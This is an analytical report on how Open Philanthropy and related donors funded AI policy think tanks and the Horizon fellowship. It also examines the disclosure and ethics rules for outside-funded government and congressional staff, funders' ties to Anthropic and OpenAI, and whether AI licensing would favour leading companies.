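Open Philanthropy supported people and research in AI policy well beyond the fellowship. The amounts for CSET come from *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which gives no amounts for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Politico's list of gifts to RAND ends in May 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* lists another from October 2023, and Open Philanthropy announced a further gift in 2024.

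| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Spent at Matheny's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before its 2019 launch | CSET | $55 million | Launch of the centre | |
| 2020 | CNAS | Politico gave no amount | Paul Scharre's work on advanced AI, one of several grants | |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support | |
| January 2022 | First class of fellows and some hosts | $2,869,940 | Training, placement and programme costs | |
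| 2022 | Horizon | $11,837,990 | General support, from Good Ventures | |
| 2022 | Horizon | $100,000 | Project support, from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund | |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on potential risks from advanced AI | Yes |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity research | Yes |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund | Yes |
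| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Yes |

Excluding CNAS, the total is about $140 million. CSET received more than two thirds, and the fellowship and Horizon together received about a tenth. Both later gifts to RAND partly funded a technology policy training programme, so Open Philanthropy also paid to train people for this work outside Horizon.

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend every RAND grant in the table as he saw fit. This puts some distance between the funder and the research. He chose to support a China research centre and a graduate school with the October gift, which a funder interested only in AI catastrophe might not have done.

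But Open Philanthropy had little need to attach conditions, because it knew Matheny's views and record well and trusted his judgement. He had been the founding director of CSET, which it had paid to launch, and it praised his work there and in the White House when it announced the 2024 gift. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point, according to the Washington Examiner.

The think tanks all defended their independence to Politico. CSET made the strongest claim, with its spokesperson saying it had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, while confirming that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. RAND cited its internal rules about funders. CNAS said it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission. Under that policy, Scharre's support for licensing is his own, but this doesn't settle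 whether the grant influenced it.

The grants matter even if all three are telling the truth. A grant for research on potential risks from advanced AI produces more research on those risks, whatever the researchers conclude, and congressional staff find more of it when they seek advice. CSET's spokesperson pointed out that some of its researchers also stress AI's real-world harms, which counts against the idea that the funder dictates subjects. Comparing researchers at one think tank who work on the same question with different funders' money would be stronger evidence, but that would be hard at CSET because Open Philanthropy has paid for almost everything.

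### Who pays Horizon

Open Philanthropy provided all of Horizon's funding in 2022. Horizon's managing director signed its first tax return in September 2023. A month later, Zwetsloot did not answer Politico's question about Open Philanthropy's share of the funding.

The public version of the return leaves out donors' names, but its figures can help identify the largest. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces the data, gives total support of $11,937,990. Charities of this kind have to show that they don't rely too heavily on a few large donors, so the form counts each donor's gifts only up to 2 percent of the total and puts the excess on a separate line. Two percent of Horizon's total is $238,760, and its excess was $11,599,230. If only one donor exceeded the limit, that donor gave the sum of the two, $11,837,990.

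That is exactly the amount Good Ventures gave, according to Grantable. The remaining $100,000 exactly matches the grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, so nobody else can have given Horizon anything that year.

Grantable and the Washington Examiner date the Good Ventures gift to 2023, perhaps because of when the foundation reported it. But Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of 2022. It spent only $222,005 that year and $4.2 million the next, so the launch money alone could have paid for the second class of fellows. Zwetsloot acknowledged in November 2023 that Open Philanthropy's grants had given Horizon "some runway" and said Horizon now had to raise money more widely. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

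Horizon did raise more money, taking in $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024. About $11.2 million of the 2024 total seems to have come from three organisations that run donor-advised funds: National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million) and Daffy ($300,000). A donor gives money to such an organisation, takes the tax deduction straight away and later recommends which charities should receive it. The organisation reports the grant under its own name, so the public filings don't show whose money it was. They also give little information about the grant's purpose. National Philanthropic Trust, for example, listed "health" for its grant to Horizon.

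The $11.2 million could have come from one original donor or from hundreds. Over the three years, Horizon took in $29.4 million. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave 41 percent of that, and investment income and a few small grants from other funders made up roughly another 5 percent. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could be anywhere from 41 to about 95 percent, depending on how much of the remaining money came from them, and the filings don't give enough detail to narrow that range.

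Grantable lists a $6.5 million grant to Horizon from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, but the income on Horizon's return for that year is too small to include it, and the grant exceeds Horizon's total income in 2023. Either the date or the amount is wrong, or the foundation was reporting on some other period. The foundation, too, runs donor-advised funds, so even a correct date wouldn't identify the donor.

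Critics can say with confidence that Open Philanthropy's money launched Horizon, but not that Horizon still depends on it. Outsiders also can't check Horizon's statement to the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, or whether it follows its rule against taking money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Horizon presumably knows who most of its large donors are, so it could publish the share of its funding that comes from the biggest one without naming anyone. That number would settle most of the argument about dependence.

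Horizon has also become harder for donors to pressure. It ended 2024 with $20 million in assets, nearly four times what it had spent that year, so a donor could not quickly close the fellowship by withdrawing support. Much of that money came from donors, however.

Horizon has funded other fellowship organisations, granting $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Levine and Zwetsloot had cited the last two as evidence that outside-funded fellows are normal. They still support that point, since both programmes are older than Horizon, but Horizon now helps to fund them.

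### Funding and placements in 2025 and 2026

The figures for individual grants stop at 2024 because funders' tax filings appear late. Information about the two years since comes mostly from Horizon's own statements. Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding opportunities. Under that rule, an executive at an AI company could still give privately through a donor-advised fund.

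Horizon's 2026 call lists past placements at the Commerce and State departments, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Foundation for American Innovation. The Washington Examiner also reports a placement at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Alumni have taken jobs at the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its secretary has attacked effective altruism. Those offices either don't regard Horizon as part of the effective altruism movement or want the expertise enough to overlook the connection.

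Horizon expects fellows in its new senior tier to lead areas of work and advise "senior decision-makers", though the host office still directs them. In 2023, hosts defended themselves by saying that experienced staff supervised the fellows, but offices will find it harder to describe senior fellows as junior helpers. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people with policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

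Horizon also helps people who never become fellows. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises a programme for, among others, final-year undergraduates who might need a few months of internship funding and mid-career professionals who need money while moving into AI policy. By early 2026 Horizon had supported more than 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting. It credits this work with "many dozens of job transitions". Somebody who gets a regular government job this way is paid by the government and would not appear on any list of outside-funded staff.

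## Is it legal, and what must be disclosed?

Whether a fellow paid by Horizon appears on any official list depends on where she works, as do the limits on what she may work on. Federal agencies can borrow outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), while the House and the Senate each have their own rules. None of these rules bans philanthropic money outright, but they restrict what a fellow may do for the organisation that pays her. It is hard to say whether she would break them by helping to write a law that the organisation merely favours.

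### Borrowing staff for an agency

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets a federal agency borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Ordinary companies do not qualify, so OpenAI could not lend an employee to the Commerce Department this way. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.

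The same definitions confirm that Politico was wrong to extend the act to Capitol Hill. They count some legislative bodies as federal agencies, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the long-unfunded Office of Technology Assessment, but they don't name the offices of members or committees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but it would be odd to argue that a senator's office is one, because both chambers already have separate rules for fellows. The mistake matters mainly because the House's rule is in one respect stricter than the act.

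The federal regulations, published online in the eCFR as *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, also require the person to have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home employer before the assignment. The agency must certify that a nonprofit is eligible. Everyone must sign a written agreement before the work starts, and the agency keeps a copy. Either the agency or the home employer can end the assignment at any time, so a nonprofit could, in principle, recall someone whose work it disliked.

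The two sides negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. OPM's guidance for agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, advises that the side that benefits more should pay the larger share, unless it can't afford to. By that reasoning, a nonprofit that pays the whole salary is the main beneficiary, although an agency that is short of money has an obvious reason not to examine who benefits more.

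The main federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the borrowed employee, whoever pays her. She may not represent outsiders in matters affecting the government or accept outside pay for her government work. The act permits her home employer's salary, so the ban on outside pay presumably applies to top-ups from somebody else. She also may not take part in a matter in which she, her family or the organisation she is connected with has a financial interest.

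That last test concerns financial interests, so an employee of a nonprofit that wants strict AI rules but earns nothing from them can go to an agency and help write those rules. Moskovitz's investments also seem to fall outside the test, because it applies to the employee's organisation and not to that organisation's donors.

It is harder to see how a new Horizon fellow would qualify under the act. Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin, so on that timetable they would not have the required 90 days of prior employment, and a one-year fellowship is not much like a career position. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on loan and not to use the programme "to facilitate career changes", which is close to Horizon's purpose. This doesn't mean that anyone broke the rules, because agencies can bring in outsiders in other ways, such as appointing them as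 special government employees, and Horizon may hire some fellows earlier. The Washington Examiner implied that Horizon's agency placements went through the IPA, but it gave no documents for them.

### Buchanan and the Schmidt precedent

The Washington Examiner did obtain documents under the Freedom of Information Act for Ben Buchanan, whose assignment was much more conventional. He was running a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had moved to the White House in March 2021 and used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring him in to work on AI policy. Universities are plainly eligible to lend staff under that act. The documents show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary and benefits.

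So the simplest complaint, that a donor was paying a White House official, doesn't fit Buchanan. A weaker one, that he had a reason not to annoy a donor, might. OPM says these agreements should guarantee the employee's old job or a comparable one afterwards, and Buchanan's old job was at a centre with one dominant donor. But he was also a Georgetown professor, which probably made him less dependent on CSET than a junior researcher would have been. The conflict-of-interest rules don't cover this kind of dependence in any case.

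Buchanan told the newspaper that he had strictly followed the law and ethics requirements, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. The Examiner did not report that he had broken any rule, and it acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean the center's donors had dictated his views.

Eric Schmidt's arrangements seem to have come closer to breaking the rules. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, summarises Politico's reporting on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. While working there, the man who became the office's chief of staff received his salary indirectly from Schmidt Futures, the former Google chief's philanthropic initiative, which had similar arrangements for other staff. The office's lawyers urged another staff member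 to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded, so they evidently saw a problem with at least one of these arrangements, though Winters does not say which rule worried them.

Schmidt had also invested in several AI companies, including one that sold to the military, so a financial conflict was easier to describe in his case than it is with a donor who mostly wants to prevent disasters. The precedent helps Open Philanthropy by showing that private money was supporting AI policy staff before Horizon's first fellows made the news, but hurts it by showing that government lawyers had already objected to one such arrangement.

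EPIC had earlier fought Schmidt over a more formal advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired. Congress and the president relied on it for recommendations, and EPIC won a court order that opened the commission's meetings and records to the public. Federal law requires advisory committees to meet in the open, but it doesn't require the same of one person on loan to the government who gives similar advice.

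### Scattered records

In *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), the Government Accountability Office examined how agencies were using the act. It reviewed 53 agreements from four likely heavy users: the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration. People on loan made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at these agencies in every year from 2016 to 2020. The agencies vetted candidates for conflicts of interest. But the Office of Personnel Management lacked complete and accurate data, so it didn't know how often the government as a whole used the programme.

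Agencies had to send OPM their agreements until the regulations changed in 1997. GAO recommended that OPM start collecting proper data, but OPM refused, saying that new reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. OPM also quoted GAO's remark that agencies generally kept accurate records, with some exceptions at Defense, as Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) recounts. GAO had seen no change by May 2024. OPM could collect the data without a new law, because the regulations already require agencies to submit any reports it requests.

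Most of the records therefore exist, but in separate agency files. Reporters can ask for an agreement if they know the official's name and agency, but they have nowhere to look up which officials come from organisations with a particular donor. Defense is an exception, which makes Bordelon's list harder to check, since he reported Horizon fellows there.

In July 2024, Senator Cruz wrote to individual agencies seeking the information. In his letter to the Commerce Department, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he asked for a list of everyone working there under the IPA or similar programmes, with their titles, offices, AI duties and written agreements. That was a sensible request, because the department has to keep the agreements. He also asked how many existing employees had taken on AI work, which would have tested his suspicion that outsiders had met the deadlines in Executive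 Order 14110. His staff had already contacted the department and received no response.

The Senate Commerce Committee described an inquiry into whether the administration was using the act to hire "Big Tech AI employees", although technology companies cannot lend staff under it. Cruz wrote that the programme supplied talent "at no cost", which was not true of Buchanan. He also named two officials as closely tied to leading AI companies: Paul Christiano of the government's AI Safety Institute, who had previously run a team at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who had previously worked at Google DeepMind. Cruz did not say that either was on an IPA assignment.

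Cruz gave the agencies until 15 July to answer, and it is unclear whether they did. Axios wrote that a lengthy investigation could follow if Republicans won the Senate that November. They did, which put Cruz in line to chair the committee.

### The foreign-agent request

In November 2024 Cruz also asked the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* sets out his case. The Centre had commented on federal AI policies, spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum and lobbied policymakers, and it was about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety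 Institute. Most of its directors were foreign citizens. Cruz called its American branch a "shell subsidiary".

Cruz's legal argument has a gap. The duty to register falls on the agent of a foreign principal, but he called the Centre a foreign principal and then concluded that it should register. He could fix this by arguing that the American branch, or the staff who lobbied in Washington, were agents of the British parent. Or he could argue that the Centre was acting for the British government, but he would need evidence that it followed the government's orders or depended on its money. A joint conference and some research collaborations are not enough to show that.

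The Centre told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent", knew of the request and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reports that Cruz wanted the documents by 12 December and that the Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would respond. It is unclear what, if anything, the department did with the request. The committee's account of the letter mentions neither Moskovitz nor the fellowships, so even a successful case would do little to establish whether Horizon's placements are legal.

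### Why the House allows fellows at all

The House starts from a much stricter principle than the agencies do. In 1977 it banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget. The commission that proposed the ban said that private businesses and other outside parties should not pay for the House's official work, and it called for a "wall" between official and private funds, according to the House Ethics Manual's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022). Later that year an ethics committee decided that the ban also covered free labour, because it saw no logical difference between giving an office money and giving it a worker.

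An exception allows an office to accept an intern or fellow if the program is mainly of educational benefit to the participant and gives no "undue advantage" to special interests.

The House allows a fellow because she is there to learn. This is awkward for the usual defence of these programmes, that Congress is short of expertise and the fellows supply it. An office that takes a fellow mainly because nobody else there understands computer chips is getting roughly the sort of private help that the House set out to ban. She may still learn a great deal, and nobody has to weigh her benefit precisely against the office's. But Horizon's new senior fellows will stretch the exception further, since an office that takes one presumably wants her years of experience. The best reply is that even an expert in AI may need to learn how a bill moves through committee.

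Horizon's ordinary fellows don't quite match the House's definition of a fellow either, which describes someone in a mid-career programme who keeps drawing her usual pay from her employer. But the House Ethics Manual is less rigid than its definitions, and one of the examples in the House Ethics Manual's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) is close to Horizon's arrangement. A visiting fellow receives a stipend and health insurance from an educational programme in Washington, and the member may accept her, provided that her duties don't benefit the programme. (She is a foreign national in the example, so they may not benefit her home country either.)

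The remaining conditions look easy for Horizon to meet. The programme must be independent of any congressional office and willing to acknowledge its sponsorship in writing. Members can choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places people in their own offices.

Enforcement is weak. Paid fellows must follow the House's code of conduct, but according to the manual, the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ, so the member is responsible instead. The House has acted on outside help before, in one case finding a significant violation by a member whose former chief of staff kept managing his schedule for 18 months after she resigned. But the cases in the manual involve volunteers, consultants and informal advisers like her, and none involves a fellow from an established programme.

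### What counts as a benefit

Under the House manual, an office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to her sponsor, or to anyone else she is affiliated with, beyond broadening her own knowledge. The manual's example is a scientist who spends a year with the Science Committee while her pharmaceutical company pays her salary. The committee may take her as long as she doesn't work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

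That case is easy because the company would make money. Suppose instead that a Horizon fellow helps a House committee draft a licensing requirement for advanced AI, and neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy would earn anything from it. Open Philanthropy would probably still be pleased, because it has spent years funding work on the risks that licensing is meant to reduce, but it is harder to say whether that counts as a benefit.

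On a narrow reading, the sponsor hasn't benefited, because a benefit has to be something like money. The manual's pharmaceutical example supports this reading. It is the only example about a fellow's work on legislation, and it rules out only bills that would directly help the company. The narrow reading also avoids an absurd result. The American Association for the Advancement of Science wants more and better science, so if pleasing a sponsor counted as a benefit, its fellows could hardly work on a science bill.

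Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reads the rule much more strictly. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, his written testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress, he described the rule as keeping fellows away from work related to their sponsor's interests. He anticipated the objection that there is little point in having an expert who can't work on her own subject, and replied that the programmes exist to educate fellows, not to give offices free labour.

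POGO had applied this standard to its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019. Fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO directly or indirectly, and some had to sell assets or step back from particular work. POGO's staff discussed only employment matters with them. Stretton said none of this was an undue burden. The same rules would be a much heavier burden for Horizon, which picks people for their interest in emerging technology, because a fellow who came to work on AI might have to spend the year on an unrelated issue.

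Still, the manual's wording gives Stretton some support. It says that foreign fellows are subject to the same restrictions as everyone else, and that an office should *therefore* not assign them "any matter of interest" to their employer or sponsor. A bill can be of interest to a foundation even if the foundation gains no money from it. The manual also says the House is cautious about outside help because a volunteer may have "his or her own agenda", which is a concern about motives as much as money.

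Under a middle reading, fellows would be barred only from working on measures their sponsor is actively pushing for. The science association's fellows could then work on most science bills, but not on one the association was campaigning for. Horizon would easily comply, since it takes no policy positions. Open Philanthropy is a more doubtful case, because it funds groups that campaign for specific rules.

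But it isn't clear that Open Philanthropy counts as the sponsor. The manual covers the sponsoring organisation and anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, but doesn't specify whether that includes a donor to the sponsor. The link was hard to deny for the first class of fellows, because Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship directly and listed the fellows by name. Later fellows work for Horizon, so if Horizon is right that it now has many donors, the legal objection has become weaker.

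Stretton criticised the AI fellowships in 2023, speaking of AI "inserting its staffers into Congress". If the fellows did represent the industry, the pharmaceutical example would apply to them almost directly and the difficult question about foundations would not arise. Whether they did depends partly on what the donors stood to gain.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who also criticised the arrangement, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the money. His remedy differs from Stretton's. Disclosure doesn't remove a fellow's conflict of interest, but it lets her colleagues discount her advice and lets voters ask the member why she is there. It also lets people who disagree about what "benefit" means argue about a specific fellow and bill.

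### Senate forms and House silence

The Senate requires a fellow's supervisor to tell its Ethics Committee who pays the fellow and how much. *Congress* (2016), a letter to House members from POGO and five other groups, quotes the rule. The supervisor reports the funding every quarter on form 41.6. The other main form is 41.4, which the fellow files after 90 days of full-time service, agreeing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Anyone may read the forms, but when Stretton testified they were not online, and readers had to visit the Senate Office of Public Records in person, which the pandemic had made harder.

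POGO reviewed 2,014 of these forms, dating from 1988 to 2016. About 16 percent of the reports on fellows did not name the source of the fellow's pay, and about 17 percent left out the amount. A 2018 follow-up covered 630 more forms, including 442 reports filed since April 2016, and found the source missing from about 14 percent and the amount missing from about 14 percent.

Those rates understate the problem, since they count only the forms that somebody filed. Stretton and his colleagues also compared the files with alumni lists that some fellowship programmes publish. One programme had 87 alumni going back to 1974. A little under half of them had been in Senate offices, and 76 percent of those Senate fellows had no paperwork on file. One senator's office filed 82 reports between 1997 and 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, although alumni lists showed fellows there in 2009. Stretton suggested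 that some fellows, sponsors or offices might not know the rules, perhaps because congressional staff turn over so quickly.

Even a completed form can mislead readers about who funds a fellow. One fellow named the American Association for the Advancement of Science as the source of the salary, when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' group that promotes its members' interests. The same could easily happen with Horizon, since a supervisor could truthfully write "Horizon" on the form without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

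POGO also found fellows whose work overlapped with their employer's business. In 2015 and 2016, Sandia National Laboratories, a government contractor, paid a fellow working for the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. The committee's senior minority member publicly thanked the fellow for working on an energy bill with provisions on power grid security, a field in which Sandia says it plays "a key role". Stretton admitted that the fellow might have avoided those provisions. The forms can show who paid a fellow but not which parts of a bill the fellow worked on, so they would not have settled the arguments about Blumenthal's or Banks's fellow either.

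The House kept no records on fellows when Stretton testified. POGO and its allies had asked it in 2016 to copy the Senate's rule, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* requires each committee to publish a monthly report with its employees' names, job titles and salaries, and the start and end dates of anyone on loan from a government agency. The rules for these reports don't mention fellows, even though the handbook counts them as staff. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2026) lists fellows under "staff not employed by the House", and people the House doesn't pay won't appear in its payroll records. There could be a disclosure rule elsewhere in the House's regulations, but these handbooks are the obvious places for one.

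The House bars fellows from carrying business cards that suggest it employs them. A lobbyist who notices that a fellow has no House business card could guess that somebody else is paying the fellow, but would still have to ask who.

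## Did the funders or allied AI companies stand to gain?

The House's rule on fellows is clearest when the organisation behind a fellow would make money from her work. Horizon and Open Philanthropy don't sell AI, so neither looks much like the drug company in the House's example. But Moskovitz bought shares in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and senior people at Open Philanthropy sat on the boards of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Mainly because of these ties, critics suspected in 2023 that the fellowships served the AI industry.

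### The ties and their dates

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described most of these ties while they were still current. Several have since ended.

| Tie | Dates | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company | 2016 | Financial | Politico still counted it as a link in 2023 |
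| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million | March 2017 | Donation, no shares | The three-year term is over |
| Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board | 2017–2021 | Role | Ended |
| Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president | Engaged by March 2017, later married | Personal, and financial through her shares | Continues |
| Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic | From 2021 | Financial | He moved them to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
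| Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board | Until May 2024 | Role | Ended |
| Jason Matheny of RAND sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | September to December 2023 | Role | Ended |

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it received the $30 million grant, and Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant brought no equity. Open Philanthropy therefore gained no claim on future profits, but it was openly buying influence over an AI developer. The grant gave Karnofsky a board seat and, jointly with one other director, oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to matter more than what the money would fund.

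Altman's investment in Asana gave him a reason to want Moskovitz's company to do well, but it gave Moskovitz no share of OpenAI. Moskovitz might have felt some goodwill towards an investor, but he later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) reproduced at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

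The ties to Anthropic were closer. Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) names Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors in the round, which Jaan Tallinn led. Tallinn also backs Lightspeed Grants, so Moskovitz wasn't the only early shareholder who funded AI safety work.

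Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance while he was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. But directors have legal duties to a company even if they own none of it. His two roles therefore conflicted, because he was choosing which AI policy research to fund while owing duties to a firm that the policies would affect. Anthropic said in May 2024 that he was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

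Matheny was in a similar position, but for a much shorter time. He joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at around the time he was recommending licensing to Congress. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the original plan was for them to choose a majority of its board within four years. Anthropic designed the Trust this way so that somebody other than shareholders could hold directors to account. RAND said it had reviewed the seat for conflicts, but Matheny left after about three months to avoid any conflict with RAND's policy work. Anthropic has since announced that the Trust appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

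Karnofsky's marriage probably involves the most money. He has said he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's seven founders. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the November 2026 IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Their combined holding was therefore worth about $140 billion. If they own equal amounts, Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion, and she would keep about $4 billion after honouring the pledge.

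In 2023, Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, and his household already stood to gain if Anthropic did well, though nobody could have counted on such sums then. He has since left Open Philanthropy, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him.

Open Philanthropy had rules for such cases. According to a public summary of its conflict policy, staff who investigate grants must list their relationships and financial interests. Its lawyers can then require an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. The examples in the summary mostly involve a relative or friend at a grantee or supplier, but the policy's definition of a conflict is broad enough to include less obvious cases, such as a grant to a think tank whose proposals might someday help a spouse's employer. The summary doesn't mention the donors' own investments.

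These disclosures are internal. When Open Philanthropy published the OpenAI grant in 2017, it disclosed Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela and the fact that he shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher and now Anthropic's chief executive. It later stopped publishing such details by default, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. This concern is understandable, but the change meant outsiders had to trust that the safeguards worked just as the ties were becoming valuable.

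### Capture theory

A tie matters to the public mainly if someone can profit from it by changing the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation. Rules that make a market hard to enter keep out new competitors, whereas a subsidy attracts competitors who claim a share of it. The few firms that benefit each gain a lot, so they organise, while each customer loses too little to bother organising. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

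In a passage from his 2024 letters quoted by the Washington Examiner, Senator Cruz accused large AI companies of influencing Biden's policy from the inside and "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda". In his account, the donors and fellows act on the industry's behalf.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, described a pattern in 1983 that fits the facts better. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, so the bootleggers made money without having to cooperate with the Baptists or even speak to them.

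In the case of AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger would be a leading company that expects a licensing requirement to hold back its rivals. Levine insists that money didn't motivate the donors or their grantees, but this answers at most half of the question, because even if he is right, OpenAI could still have profited from the law they wanted.

The analogy is imperfect because Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic, while Yandle's Baptists had no stake in the liquor trade. Critics can reasonably ask whether he was both Baptist and bootlegger, but the answer depends on whether licensing would have helped Anthropic at all.

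### When a licence protects the leaders

Raji expected licensing to entrench the leading companies, while Levine expected rules for the most powerful models to burden only those companies. Either could be right, depending on how the rule is written.

Suppose every AI developer needs a licence that costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. (All the figures here are invented.) A large company with $2 billion in revenue and a 20 percent profit margin makes $400 million, so the licence takes a twentieth of its profit. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and the same margin makes $8 million, so the licence leaves it with a $12 million loss, and it probably closes.

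Even so, the large company hasn't necessarily gained. It paid $20 million for the licence, and taking over all the start-up's customers at its usual margin earns it another $8 million. It gains overall only if the licence drives out rivals with more than $100 million in combined revenue. If three such start-ups close, it earns $24 million from their customers and is $4 million better off. A fixed cost therefore helps an established firm when it has many small rivals whose customers would switch to it, but is otherwise mostly a burden.

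Now suppose the licence applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The start-up trains no models that expensive, so it pays nothing, while the large company still pays $20 million. In this situation, which Levine described, the rule slightly favours the start-up.

But the start-up might later raise enough money to train a $110 million model and compete directly with the leaders. The licence would then add 18 percent to its training costs, compared with 1 percent for a company that spends $2 billion on training. Levine was thinking of start-ups and independent researchers who would stay below the threshold, and such a rule would seem to spare them. Raji's argument is stronger for the few firms that might catch up with OpenAI, which are also the rivals OpenAI has most reason to fear.

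A licence costs money to obtain, and the government can also refuse to grant it. Licensing could badly hurt the leading companies if officials sometimes rejected their new models, but if officials mostly rejected newcomers, it would protect the leaders far more than paperwork could. In an email about the RAND draft, Jeff Alstott wrote of licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Keeping the number of developers small is a large part of the purpose for someone who fears that any careless developer could cause a disaster. Raji sees it as the way monopolies entrench themselves. Some of this disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone knew the compliance costs exactly, since the safety advocates may accept less competition in exchange for fewer dangerous projects.

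### What the companies and donors did

Leaders of top AI companies disagreed about licensing, although one would expect them all to support it if it plainly benefited their companies. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he was against it because it "looks like picking winners". Their disagreement fits Stigler's theory quite well, since OpenAI was ahead, while Anthropic was two years old and might not have been among the winners.

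The disagreement over licensing fits less well with the theory that Open Philanthropy's grantees were working to enrich Moskovitz. He owned shares in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had received no shares in OpenAI for its grant. Yet Matheny at RAND and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy funded, both recommended the licensing that Anthropic's co-founder opposed. A donor who mainly wanted to raise the price of his Anthropic shares probably wouldn't support that. But a tweet is limited evidence of the company's interests, since a company can oppose a rule in public while expecting to do well under it.

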